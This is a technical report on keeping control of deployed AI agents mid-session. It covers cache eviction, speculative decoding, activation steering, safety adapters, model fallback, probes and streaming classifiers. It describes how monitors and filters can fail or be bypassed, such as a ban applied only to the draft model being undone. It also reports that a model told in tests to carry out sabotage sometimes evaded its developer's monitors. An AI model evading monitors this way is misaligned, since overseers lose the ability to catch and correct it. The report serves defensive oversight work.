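*Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) proposes a stricter test. The operator sets a limit on how often compression may noticeably harm the result, and the server uses the full cache unless a compressed one meets that limit with statistical confidence. With Llama and a limit of 5%, SnapKV passed on one set of long-document tasks when it kept 75% of the cache, but no compressed cache passed on a second set. An operator could apply the same procedure to users' attempts to break the operator's rules, where the acceptable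 failure rate would presumably be well below 5%.

The open-source SparseEngine now includes PACE's methods for choosing and renumbering tokens, so token-dropping is available outside the laboratory. Operators who run their own models can turn token-dropping off, or exempt the system prompt and any late warnings from it. Users of a hosted model can't inspect its cache, but they can place a harmless rule early in a long test session and check whether the agent still follows it at the end.

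## Does speculative decoding get in the way of a mid-session change?

Dropping tokens from the cache can make a model stop following a rule that is still in its prompt. Speculative decoding might seem to carry a similar risk, because a small draft model proposes most of the tokens before the large target model checks them. For example, if an operator bans axios at request 60, the draft model, which is worse at following instructions, might keep proposing to install it. The concern is that those proposals could reach the harness.

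With the standard algorithm, the draft model's proposed tokens appear in the output only as often as the target model would have produced the same text on its own. The algorithm comes from *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022), which presents it as a way to generate text faster "without any changes to the outputs".

### How the server checks a guess

The draft model proposes the next few tokens, say four. The target model processes them in one pass and computes its own probabilities for the token at each of those four positions and at the fifth.

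The server then goes through the guesses in order. If the draft model gave a token probability q and the target model gives it probability p, the server accepts the token with probability

min(1, p/q)

Speculative decoding always accepts a guessed token if its probability under the target model, p, is at least as high as its probability under the draft model, q. When it rejects a token, it discards the remaining guesses and draws a replacement with probability proportional to p − q, excluding tokens where p − q is negative. If it accepts all four guesses, it adds a fifth token drawn from the target model's last set of probabilities.

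In this example, axios has just been banned and there are only two possible next words. The ban has changed the target model's predictions but has had little effect on the draft model's.

| Next word | Draft model (q) | Target model (p) | Chance of accepting the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| install | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1/7 |
| skip | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1 |

The draft model proposes "install" 70% of the time and the server accepts a seventh of those guesses, so "install" appears 10% of the time. The draft model proposes "skip" the other 30% of the time, and the server always accepts it. In the remaining 60% of cases, the server rejects "install" and always replaces it with "skip", the only word to which the target model gives a higher probability than the draft model does. "Skip" therefore appears 90% of the time, and both words appear with exactly the target model's probabilities.

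The same argument holds for a full vocabulary. Each token is drafted and accepted with probability min(p, q), and where p is larger than q, replacements supply the difference.

A new rule therefore affects the agent just as it would without speculation. If the target model would still install axios 10% of the time, speculation won't prevent that. The rule doesn't need to be in the draft model's context, although including it should improve the draft model's predictions.

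According to *speculative decoding*, a guide to Modular's MAX server, the draft model needs its own KV cache. Editing an early rule therefore invalidates two caches, but the draft model's should be much quicker to rebuild. Editing the draft model's cache in place would also be fairly safe, because outdated values there could only make its guesses worse.

The guarantee covers output probabilities, not the exact text. vLLM's *Speculative Decoding* describes the method as lossless up to hardware precision, and warns that rounding and changes in batch size can alter individual outputs.

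### How much speed could a rule change cost?

In the example, the server rejected 60% of the draft model's guesses. A draft model that predicts the new behaviour poorly makes the agent slower, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate of the slowdown.

If the server accepts each guess with the same probability a, every pass of the target model yields one token for certain, a second with probability a, a third with probability a², and so on. With k guesses, the expected number of tokens per pass is

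1 + a + a² + … + aᵏ = (1 − aᵏ⁺¹) / (1 − a)

The table uses four guesses per pass and the median reply in *TraceLab*, 214 tokens. The acceptance rates are illustrations, not measurements.

| Acceptance rate | Tokens per pass | Passes for a 214-token reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4.10 | 52 |
| 0.8 | 3.36 | 64 |
| 0.6 | 2.31 | 93 |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 130 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 214 |

If the acceptance rate falls from 0.8 to 0.6, generating the same text takes 46% more passes through the target model. The median *TraceLab* request took 4.9 seconds to generate, so the extra passes would add about two seconds to a request of that length, or less if part of the 4.9 seconds was spent on prefill.

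Researchers don't seem to have measured acceptance before and after a policy change in an agent session. For a narrow rule such as the axios ban, there's good reason to expect little effect on acceptance. When the target model rejects "install" and replaces it with "skip", the draft model continues from "skip" and no longer has to predict the decision. Most of the reply is ordinary code or explanation that the rule doesn't affect.

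A rule that changes everything the agent writes could slow generation more. In *Steering Pretrained Drafters during Speculative Decoding*, Berdoz, Rheinboldt and Wattenhofer (2026) paired Llama 3.1 8B with a one-billion-parameter draft model that proposed eight tokens at a time. This setup produced 6.4 tokens per pass on programming problems but only 4.0 on summaries. Requiring the agent to justify every command in writing might cause a similar drop, simply because prose is harder to predict than code.

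Acceptance varied much less between tasks in Abdellatif (2026), *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, which tested an older and weaker pair of models. It ranged from 0.52 for maths to 0.57 for chat.

Changing the language can also make speculative decoding less effective. In *Training-free Dropout Sampling for Semantic Token Acceptance in Speculative Decoding*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested EAGLE-3, a small drafting component that uses the target model's internal state. With a version trained on English text, the server accepted markedly fewer tokens at a time on Korean conversations, but answer quality stayed about the same.

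An operator who runs vLLM can measure how a particular rule affects the acceptance rate of drafted tokens. The server counts drafted and accepted tokens, and Kadadekar (2026), in *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero*, read these counters before and after each request to calculate its acceptance rate. Comparing the requests just before and after the rule is added isn't enough, because acceptance also changes as a session grows. *TraceSpec* (2026) measured three drafting methods in agents. Acceptance rose with context length in web research, but in software repair it peaked between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and declined at the longest lengths. A fair test would run the same saved session with and without the new rule.

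Long replies are another possible cause of lower acceptance. In *Test-Time Speculation* (2026), the accepted length fell from 3.7 tokens early in a very long output to 1.5 near the end. With EAGLE-3 it fell to 1.1 after about 20,000 tokens, which left almost no speedup. *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position* (2026) found no such decline when the draft model was an independent small language model. This fits the explanation that specialised drafters do badly on outputs longer than those they trained on. Most agent replies are far too short for this to matter, but a long stretch of reasoning about a new rule might be long enough.

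An ordinary policy change seems unlikely to slow speculative decoding more than prompts designed to make the draft model guess badly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed such prompts in *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding*. On school maths problems, the prompts cut tokens per pass from 6.03 to 3.68 and raised the time per answer by 62%, while accuracy barely changed. On programming problems, the time per answer rose by 142%, but the speeds in the paper imply that the answers were also about two-thirds longer.

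Low acceptance matters more on a busy server. LMSYS's *DSpark in SGLang* (2026) explains that with B requests in a batch and K guesses for each, the target model must check B × K tokens at every step. With 100 sessions and four guesses each, that is 400 tokens, and the work spent on rejected ones is wasted. Past a certain load, speculation takes more time than it saves. If an operator sends 10,000 sessions a rule that the draft model handles badly, all of them could waste more work at once.

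Servers can limit this waste by drafting or checking fewer tokens. DSpark checks fewer tokens when the draft model is unsure of them. SGLang's *Adaptive Speculative Decoding* describes a setting that changes the number of drafted tokens while the server is running, but it works only with EAGLE drafters that propose a single sequence of tokens instead of several branches.

### A draft model trained to be harmful

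In experiments from June 2026, Kadadekar tested whether the mathematical guarantee holds in real software. Kadadekar checked whether a draft model's behaviour could influence the target model's responses to harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and questions designed to reveal bias or false beliefs.

The most demanding test used a draft model trained to prefer harmful answers. On its own, it refused 2% of harmful requests, compared with 93% for the ordinary version. Kadadekar paired each version with the same three-billion-parameter Llama target model. All 4,006 outputs were byte-for-byte identical between the two pairings, and the target model refused 79% of the harmful requests in both.

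Speculative decoding produced the same output as the target model running alone in 91% of 2,859 comparisons. Kadadekar attributes the differences in the rest to rounding. Only ten of these differences changed the safety score, and refusal rates were the same with and without speculative decoding for all three pairs of models.

The study had a core of 16,783 samples and an expansion of 48,072. In the expansion, 4,006 samples came from a 70-billion-parameter model that Kadadekar ran only with speculation, so they can't show whether speculation changed anything.

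All the tests ran at temperature zero, where the target model always picks its likeliest token. The check then only tests whether the draft model guessed that token, which leaves little room for leakage. Kadadekar used one version of vLLM and two model families, and didn't test EAGLE, long conversations or agents. No rule changed during a test. The results are good evidence that a bad draft model doesn't make a server less safe under these conditions, but much weaker evidence about an agent that samples at a higher temperature.

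At higher temperatures, the server also needs the draft model's probabilities, but software has sometimes failed to use them. In a code change to vLLM, the developer WoosukKwon (2025) described a bug in which the server sampled draft tokens at random but ignored their probabilities when checking them. This kind of error can distort the output or only lower the acceptance rate, depending on what values the server uses instead.

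A year later, bedeks (2026) reported in *Wire draft_probs into probabilistic draft_model rejection* that vLLM's "probabilistic" setting wasn't receiving these probabilities either. Kadadekar had used that setting to test a looser acceptance rule. The bug report suggests the setting was a version of the standard check, so Kadadekar's study may not have tested looser acceptance.

### Why looser checks weaken the guarantee

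The standard check rejects a guess even when it means the same as what the target model would have written. Some methods accept more of these guesses to gain speed, so their output no longer exactly follows the target model's probabilities.

If a server accepts any guess to which the target model gives at least a 10% chance, "install" just qualifies in the axios example. The draft model proposes it 70% of the time and the server always accepts it, so the agent chooses "install" in 70% of cases instead of 10%. The agent's behavior follows the draft model's probability, even though the target model's probability reflects the ban.

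Lee and colleagues show how a looser check can fail outside the conditions it was built for. Auto-Judge trains a small component to decide which differences between the two models matter. A version trained on maths kept accepting long runs of tokens on IFEval, a test of instruction following, but the answers got worse. EAGLE-3 lost speed on Korean text but kept its quality because it still used the strict check. For an operator adding an urgent rule, losing speed is better than losing quality.

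*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes a method called SPRINTER, in which a separate verifier checks the draft and calls the target model only when it rejects part of it. If the verifier accepts text that violates the new rule, the target model isn't called to correct it.

Deployed servers offer looser checks too. SGLang's *speculative decoding* lists two acceptance thresholds, both set to 1.0 by default, and lower values make the server accept more guesses. Modular's *SpeculativeConfig* includes relaxed acceptance for the model's thinking, also off by default. Relaxing only the thinking could still affect what the agent does, even though the harness doesn't act on the thinking directly, because the model is likely to work out there whether a new rule applies, and the final command follows from it.

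vLLM and MAX also have a "synthetic" mode that accepts guesses at a preset rate so that developers can estimate possible speedups. In MAX, this mode ignores the target model's real scores. It should never run on a server whose agents can take real actions.

An operator who uses a looser acceptance check for ordinary work should retest it with each important new rule, at the temperature the agent uses. Users of a hosted model can't choose the acceptance check, so they have to test the agent's behaviour instead.

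### Banned tokens and safety filters

In the cases so far, the operator has changed the prompt and left the target model's probabilities alone. Some safety measures change the probabilities directly, for instance by setting a banned token's probability to zero. These measures don't change the prompt, so the history stays cached, but the server has to apply them in the right place.

Suppose the operator bans the word "install" but the server applies the ban only to the draft model, which then always proposes "skip". The target model still gives "skip" a 90% probability, so the server rejects the proposal 10% of the time and replaces it with "install", the only other option. This restores the target model's original probabilities and undoes the ban.

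The server must therefore change the target model's probabilities before it compares them with the draft model's. Applying the ban to the draft model too improves only speed, because the server then rejects fewer of the draft model's guesses.

Speculative decoding makes a restriction harder to apply when the allowed tokens depend on the preceding text. For example, a grammar for tool calls may allow a comma at one position and require a closing bracket at the next. With four guessed tokens, the server has to work out the allowed tokens at five positions, assuming at each that it will accept the earlier guesses, and backtrack if it rejects one.

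Speculative decoding creates the same difficulty for safety-guided decoding. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) propose a filter that uses a classifier to estimate, for each possible next token, how likely the finished response is to be safe if the model chooses that token. The model may choose only tokens that score above a threshold. With speculation, the classifier would have to score candidates at every guessed position, including those the server later discards.

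A filter that rarely intervenes should have little effect on acceptance, because it mostly leaves the target model's probabilities unchanged. Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper limit on unnecessary interventions for a perfect classifier. If the model would answer each prompt safely 95% of the time, a threshold of 0.2 would alter at most 1.3% of the safe responses. Real classifiers make mistakes, so Einbinder and colleagues also show how to set the threshold using a sample of safe responses.

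### Watermarks

A watermark helps people trace text back to the model that wrote it. The server uses secret pseudorandom numbers to choose among the likely tokens, and a detector that can reproduce those numbers checks whether the text correlates with them. An operator might turn watermarking on partway through a session, for example after learning that an agent's reports are leaking.

The strongest watermarks let the pseudorandom numbers completely determine each token, which can reduce agreement between the draft and target models. Suppose the target model gives words A and B a 50% chance each, and the draft model gives A and C a 50% chance each. The standard check accepts half of the draft model's guesses. The Gumbel-max watermark, a well-known scheme, assigns each word a pseudorandom number and, between equally likely words, picks the one with the highest number. If both models use the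 same numbers, they agree only when A's number is higher than both B's and C's, which happens a third of the time.

Hu and Huang proved in 2024 that no method can always keep both the full watermark and the highest possible acceptance rate. Their proof requires the output to match one particular watermarked distribution exactly, but detection needs only a strong connection between the tokens and the pseudorandom numbers. In *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency* (2026), He, Li and colleagues therefore avoid this limit by also using a pseudorandom number to decide whether to accept each guess. They prove that this gives the strongest possible watermark at full speculative efficiency, and their experiments showed better detection with no loss of efficiency.

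### Which combinations work?

Whether an operator can use these measures with speculation depends on the server's software.

| Software | Feature | With speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Output that must follow a grammar | Supported through a change proposed in 2025 |
| vLLM | Restricting output to a list of allowed tokens | Could crash before a fix in March 2026 |
| vLLM 0.14 | The operator's own code for changing probabilities | Refused with an error |
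| SGLang | Looser acceptance thresholds | Supported, but strict by default |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Output that must follow a grammar | Supported |
| Modular MAX | Output that must follow a grammar | Not supported |

The vLLM change by benchislett (2025), *Enable Speculative Decoding with Structured Outputs*, checks the draft model's guesses against the grammar without advancing the server's recorded position in the grammar, because the server may still reject the guesses. NVIDIA's *Combining Guided Decoding and Speculative Decoding* describes similar support and calls one version of it the most challenging combination the team had attempted.

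The crash that kkt-cohere (2026) fixed occurred when an operator supplied a list of allowed tokens without certain other settings. vLLM 0.14 rejects, with an error message, custom code of the kind that a new safety filter or watermark might need. A crash is disruptive, but both failures alert the operator that the change isn't working, so they are less dangerous than a server that accepts a filter and then ignores it.

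Operators can test for that failure by banning a very common word and generating a few thousand tokens with speculation on. If the word appears even once, the ban isn't reaching the target model's side of the check. They should run the test on both vLLM and SGLang, and repeat it after each upgrade.

When a safety filter doesn't work with speculative decoding, the operator can turn speculation off and accept slower replies. But vLLM reads its speculation settings when the server starts, so turning speculation off mid-session may mean restarting the server or moving the session to another one. The new server would have to process the whole history again unless it could load the old cache. An operator who expects to need such a filter in an emergency could keep a server without speculation ready and test moving a long session to it beforehand.

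## Can one session in a shared batch be steered, moved to another model or stopped?

vLLM applies its speculative decoding setting to every session it runs, so turning it off for one session can mean restarting the server or moving that session. The same problem affects other safety measures. An operator who suspects that one agent is misbehaving may want to change how the model computes for that agent, hand its work to another model or stop it, without disturbing dozens of other sessions on the same server.

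### What sessions in a batch share

With continuous batching, the server builds a new batch for every pass through the model. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes how the server stacks the tokens from all active requests into one table, with a row of numbers for each token. If agents A and B are each producing their next token while agent C has just received a 300-token warning about axios, the table has 302 rows.

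| Rows | Session | Stage | What attention can draw on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Decoding | A's history |
| 2 | B | Decoding | B's history |
| 3–302 | C | Prefill of the warning | C's history and the earlier rows of the warning |

All 302 rows go through the same weight matrices, so the server reads the weights (16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each) only once per pass. In attention, each row uses only its own session's KV cache, so the ban in C's prompt can't affect A or B.

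An operator can give any session in a shared batch different text, but changing the computation for just one session is harder because the server runs the whole batch through the same fixed sequence of operations.

### Steering one session

Activation steering changes a token's activation, the vector that represents it at a given layer:

new activation = old activation + c × v

Here v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and c sets the strength. Developers can find v by comparing a model's activations on prompts with and without a certain instruction. The method suits broad tendencies, such as refusing harmful requests, but it's hard to imagine a vector for an instruction as specific as "don't install axios 1.14.1".

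Steering can also be conditional. In Blum and colleagues' running example, the server compares an activation at layer 12 with a stored pattern for harmful requests. If the two are similar enough, it adds a refusal vector at layers 15 to 23. The check and the change happen in the same pass, before the model chooses its next token.

The difficulty comes from how servers run the GPU. Each pass consists of many small operations, and the CPU wastes time launching each one separately. *Breaking the Ice* (2026), a study of vLLM's startup, explains that the server therefore makes a trial pass when it starts and records the sequence of operations as a CUDA graph. From then on it replays the recording. Each batch size needs its own recording, which fixes the operations and the memory addresses they use.

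Researchers usually steer a model with a hook, a few lines of Python that run at a chosen layer, but the recording doesn't include those lines. An operator can restart the server and record again, but Blum and colleagues measured restarts of 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B. The server handles no requests during a restart, and every active request loses its KV cache. The operator can instead run the model without recordings, but two research tools that do this, NNsight and TransformerLens, increased the time per token by 154% and 443% respectively when they steered a single layer.

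A hook also has to locate the target session's rows, which move as sessions join and leave the batch. Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, a plug-in from the UK government's code repository, looks up where each request's tokens begin and steers only the target's rows, so steered and unsteered sessions can share a batch.

OrigaMI avoids the restart by building the steering operation into the recording in advance. The operation reads a small table at a fixed memory address, which holds one bit for each combination of request and intervention. The server refills the table before every pass. If C's bit is 1 and the bits for A and B are 0, the operation changes only C's rows, and the recording stays the same.

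Blum and colleagues tested nine interventions, some of which only read activations, on models with between 8 and 123 billion parameters. Throughput fell by 1.84% on average. Running six interventions together reduced it by 9.7%, and the loss disappeared once all six were off. An operator could therefore install several, leave them off and switch one on in an emergency. But they must be installed before the server starts, so they help only with dangers that somebody foresaw.

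These tests measured speed on 512-token prompts, which are much shorter than an agent's history. Where no published steering vector existed, the researchers used random ones, since the values don't affect speed. They did confirm that a published refusal vector had its intended effect on Llama.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's plug-in for reading and changing activations, which it says standard vLLM cannot do. The November version keeps the CUDA graphs by default and lets each request override the steering vector, its strength and the layers. EasySteer, another extension of vLLM, is about as fast as OrigaMI for simple steering, but more complex interventions can cut its throughput by up to 39%.

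Prefix caching is a bigger problem for agents than the overhead. If the operator turns steering on at request 61, the server already holds keys and values for the whole history, computed without steering. The server can keep the old cache and steer only the new tokens, or it can reprocess 119,000 tokens with steering on. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions for requests that share a cached prefix, as requests in an agent session do.

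Similarly, tokens processed while steering was on keep their steered values after it is turned off. vLLM can include a label called a cache salt in its block hashes, and a harness could force a clean prefill by changing the salt whenever steering changes. Steering only the new tokens is probably good enough for a temporary increase in caution, but the operator should test steering with that setup, because many published results come from short prompts.

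*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) proposes changing the stored keys and values once instead of adding a vector at every step. On one H100, this took about 10 milliseconds per token, the same as without steering, while ordinary activation steering took about 15. According to the paper, a small change in the strength of ordinary steering can also ruin the output completely. This makes it risky to guess at the strength during an emergency.

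### Switching on a safety adapter

An adapter can carry more complicated behaviour than a single vector, such as extra care with unfamiliar packages. LoRA, the usual kind, leaves the model's weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

adapted weights = W + B × A

vLLM can apply a different adapter to each request in a batch because adapters all have the same form. The problem is again the cached history, whose keys and values came from W, while the adapted model would have computed them from W + BA. vLLM's hashes include the adapter's identity, so a session gets no cache hits when it switches adapter at request 61.

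Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, measured how this affects a busy server. With ordinary adapters, queueing time began to climb steeply at prompt lengths as short as 512 tokens. Splitting the long prefills into chunks didn't prevent this. A session that switches adapter can therefore delay other sessions on the same server, even though their computation hasn't changed.

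Their remedy is Activated LoRA, a design from IBM in which the adapter affects only the tokens after a special activation sequence:

| Part of the prompt | Weights used for keys and values |
|---|---|
| Before the activation sequence | W |
| From the activation sequence on | W + BA |

The earlier part is identical to what the base model computes, so the adapter can reuse the base model's cache without approximation. During training, the adapter learns to work with a history it hasn't processed. Li and colleagues changed vLLM's hashing so that the two models can reuse each other's cached blocks. For a 1,024-token prompt, 84% of tokens were found in the cache, compared with 0% for an ordinary adapter.

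The advantage grows with context length. At 65,000 tokens, Activated LoRA produced its first token more than 100 times as fast as an ordinary adapter on the largest models, and a complete 16-token answer up to 58 times as fast. The tests used random adapters and random prompts, so they measure only speed. Li and colleagues report that Activated LoRA's accuracy is competitive with ordinary LoRA's, with slight losses on more complex tasks, including those with multi-token outputs. Those losses are a reason for caution if the adapter will write an agent's code for the next hundred requests.

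Switching back also takes extra computation because, as *Activated LoRA* (2025) points out, the base model can't reuse what the adapter generated. If the operator activates the adapter at request 60 and drops it at request 80, the base model has to reprocess the text from those 20 requests. That is about 22,000 tokens at *TraceLab*'s median sizes, still far less than the whole history.

It might be more natural to let the base model keep working and call the adapter for a brief check before each risky action. Li and colleagues tested this pattern, in which the base model writes, an adapter evaluates the text in 16 tokens, and the base model continues. An Activated LoRA checker reads the agent's cache of the conversation, so it doesn't have to build its own as a separate checking model would.

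### LiveLoRA's exact update

Activated LoRA leaves the old history as the base model processed it. *LiveLoRA* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the history, so that the session continues as if the new adapter had processed it from the start. The result is exact because the method restricts what the adapter may change.

The adapter sits only in the model's final block. Everything below it is frozen, so each token arrives at that block with the same vector u under every version of the adapter. For keys and values, matrix A is also fixed, and only B changes between versions. When the server first processes a token, it stores two results that no update can alter: the base value Wu and a short vector z = Au. It can then compute the value for any later version as

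new value = Wu + new B × z

leaving out a constant scale and bias. With single numbers in place of matrices, suppose Wu is 2.0 and z is 0.5. An old B of 0.4 gives 2.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2.2, and a new B of −0.6 gives 1.7. The server never has to run the lower layers again. Keys work the same way, with the rotation for position applied afterwards. The server finally reruns the last token through the final block to get up-to-date probabilities for the next one.

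Huang and colleagues prove that the result matches a full prefill in exact arithmetic. Hardware rounds numbers, so small differences remain, but in repeated updates the most likely next token was the same as when they replayed the final block over the history.

The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Nvidia H200. Updating one session took about 17 milliseconds at 2,000 tokens and 18 at 32,700, while a full prefill took 41 and 919 milliseconds. At the longer length, the update was about 51 times as fast as the prefill. For 32 sessions of 8,000 tokens each, it was 69 times as fast.

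Saving the extra values and guarding the update slows every token the server generates, making generation about 4.8% slower than ordinary cached decoding. Huang and colleagues calculate that, at 8,000 tokens of history, this slowdown cancels out the time saved by an update after about 600 generated tokens. The median *TraceLab* request produces 214, so if an operator changes the adapter less often than about every three requests, LiveLoRA would take more time in total than a full prefill. The comparison should favor LiveLoRA more with longer histories. LiveLoRA might still be worth using for safety if the priority is applying the new version quickly.

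There are two larger doubts about using it for a safety adapter. Huang and colleagues used random updates and didn't test whether an adapter confined to the final block can learn anything useful. Most of the computation that determines what the model does has also probably happened before the final block, and the refusal example above steers in the middle layers. LiveLoRA can also handle adapters in earlier blocks, but the server then has to replay all the blocks from there upward.

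LiveLoRA moves all the active sessions in a server process to the new version together, so it would suit a policy change for a whole fleet better than intervening in one misbehaving session. The sessions also have to run under LiveLoRA from the start, since the server needs the stored values for every token in the history.

### Moving the session to another model

Operators using a hosted model can't steer it or load adapters, but they can switch to another model. Claude's apps and Claude Code switch automatically when a safety classifier flags a request, but API customers have to set this up themselves.

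Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how the API can move a refused request to another model. The classifier assigns a category, such as cybersecurity or biology, and the server looks up the recommended fallback model for it. If the category has one, the server runs the same request on that model and returns a single response that names the model. Some categories have no fallback, so the refusal stands. An operator can also list up to three fallback models in order of preference.

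The new model starts without a cache, so the server has to process the entire history again. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund of the extra cost, so the operator pays as though the conversation had always been on the new model. The refund doesn't shorten the wait while the server reprocesses the history, and it isn't available for Claude Haiku 5.5.

The fallback model also loses the agent's earlier reasoning, because none of the permitted fallback models can read the refusing model's thinking blocks. It has the commands and results from 60 requests, but not the plan that connected them. If the first model had noted only in its thinking that a package looked malicious, the fallback model would have to detect this again. But a bad plan in those blocks doesn't carry over either. When the session returns to the original model, that model can read both sets of thinking.

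If the classifier fires partway through a streamed response, the fallback model continues from the text already produced. It doesn't receive the first model's thinking or unfinished tool calls, which the harness has to drop from the history. In a non-streamed response, the fallback model starts over without the partial text.

After a switch, the server sends the conversation's later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour, which avoids repeating the same refusal at every step. Anthropic calls the feature best-effort, so the server may try the original model again at any time. An operator shouldn't rely on it to keep a session on a weaker model; setting the model explicitly is safer.

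Switching models can also drop a safety rule that was added partway through a session. Claude Sonnet 5.5 falls back to Sonnet 5, which doesn't accept system messages partway through a conversation. Anthropic advises developers to leave such messages out of requests to models that don't accept them. If the axios ban is in one of those messages, the new model never receives it. The harness should copy the ban into the top-level system prompt for these requests. This adds almost no computation during a switch, but the altered request no longer qualifies for the refund.

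The fallback setting has two other gaps. If the fallback model is overloaded or over its rate limit, the operator gets the refusal back, so a fleet needs spare capacity on both models. The setting also doesn't cover model calls that a tool makes, so an agent that launches helper agents has to configure fallback for each one.

OpenAI's closest equivalent lets the user decide whether to switch models. When an automated system flags a GPT-5.6 request involving cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may hold the response while it runs an additional check. Codex displays a notice and may offer to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster, less capable model that skips this check. After repeated flags, the check can apply to every request from the account, including unrelated ones, so an agent may become slower without any change to its own session.

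### Watching a response and stopping it

A streaming classifier examines a response while the model is producing it. The simplest kind is a separate language model that reads the text, which can add a lot of computation. A probe adds much less because it uses activations the main model has already computed. A basic probe multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the activation has 4,096 numbers, that takes about 4,000 multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs roughly 8 billion to process one token.

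Probes miss things that a full classifier would catch, so Anthropic combines the two in a cascade, where only suspicious exchanges go on to a check that takes more computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that such a system added less than a fortieth as much computation as a classifier that examines every exchange, and an eighth as much as a two-stage cascade without probes. In over 1,700 hours of attempts, no tester found a universal jailbreak that consistently extracted highly detailed answers to all the target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

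Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect misuse, according to Blum and colleagues. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company added activation-based classifiers with GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, it also monitors agents' reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour, whether or not a user asked for that behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says this monitoring covers all external use of the model with tools, at "significant compute cost", but gives no figure.

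On an operator's own server, the overhead of monitoring depends on what the monitor reads. An ordinary probe on one layer had among the lowest overheads of the interventions Blum and colleagues tested. Reading attention scores is harder, because fast attention software discards them as it goes. Their method for saving the largest scores increased the time per token by 4.9%, compared with 22.7% for recalculating them. Sparse autoencoders, which translate activations into thousands of more interpretable features, added 2.6–9.1% on one layer and 13.5–42.8% on five. In one test they also took up 11.5 GB on each GPU, which left room for about 35 concurrent requests instead of 50.

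Checks on an agent are most useful before the model acts. IBM's plug-in includes a probe that reads the activation of the last token in the prompt and estimates whether the agent's next action will follow a malicious instruction from a tool result. The harness could use this estimate to hold back the next tool call. Ko and colleagues present the probe as a demonstration and don't report how often it is right.

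Continuous batching makes it easy to stop one session after a monitor raises an alarm. The server leaves that session out of the next batch and continues running the others. OrigaMI copies probe scores to the CPU between passes, when the server schedules the next requests. Servers can generate slightly past the stopping point, and vLLM discards the extra tokens. At *TraceLab*'s median speed of roughly 23 milliseconds per token, stopping two tokens late adds about a twentieth of a second. A slow classifier would add far more delay than batching does.

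Stopping a session doesn't immediately erase its cache. vLLM marks the session's blocks as free, but a later request can still reuse them until the server needs the space. The operator could therefore cancel a response, append a warning and resume with nearly the whole history cached.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a classifier refusal before resuming, because the refusals will otherwise continue. If the offending text arrived in the latest step, the cache for earlier steps can still be used. If the text has been in the history since request 20, removing it means reprocessing everything after that point. In Managed Agents, a session goes idle after a refusal, and the operator can change its tools while it is idle.

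The API returns a refusal as a successful response, so alerts triggered only by errors won't fire, and an unattended agent might sit idle for hours. Operators should count refusals separately.

OpenAI's monitor pauses a suspicious task in ChatGPT or Codex and may ask the user to review the action. In the API, it stops the task. OpenAI warns that the monitor may interrupt legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. It can also miss suspicious actions. In tests where OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out certain acts of sabotage, the model sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors.

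Some stops affect far more than one session. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that an API customer can temporarily lose access to the model after repeated suspicious activity. If the operator sends an identifier for each end user, OpenAI may suspend only that user. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation, so one user's agents could cause the other 10,000 sessions to stop. Operators can easily reduce this risk by adding the identifiers in advance.

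Stopping the model can't take back text that somebody has already read, or an email or command that the harness has already sent. It also can't undo searches or other tool calls that ran on the provider's servers earlier in the same response. If the harness retries such a request from the beginning, those calls may run again. Anthropic lets the harness continue from the partial response instead, which prevents the repetition.

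An abrupt stop may also leave a task half done. An agent that was rolling back a malicious version of axios might have edited the project's list of packages but not yet removed the installed copy. Before restarting the agent, the operator should check the state of the project as well as the conversation.

| Measure | What it needs from the server | Effect on the cache | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
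| Steering | A way to change one request's activations, preferably within the CUDA graph | Old entries stay unsteered unless the server recomputes them | Plug-ins for vLLM; OrigaMI is a prototype |
| Safety adapter, ordinary LoRA | Support for different adapters in one batch | Complete miss after the switch | Available in vLLM |
| Safety adapter, Activated LoRA | Changes to hashing and to how the server applies the adapter | History before activation stays cached | Public extension of vLLM |
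| Safety adapter, LiveLoRA | An adapter in the final block, and extra stored values from the start | Final block's entries updated exactly; the rest kept | Research prototype that updates all sessions together |
| Move to another model | A second model with spare capacity | New model starts with none | Automatic in Claude Code and Claude's apps, optional in Anthropic's API; OpenAI offers a manual retry |
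| Filtering and stopping | A classifier or probe, and removal of requests between passes | History stays reusable until the server evicts it | Deployed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google |
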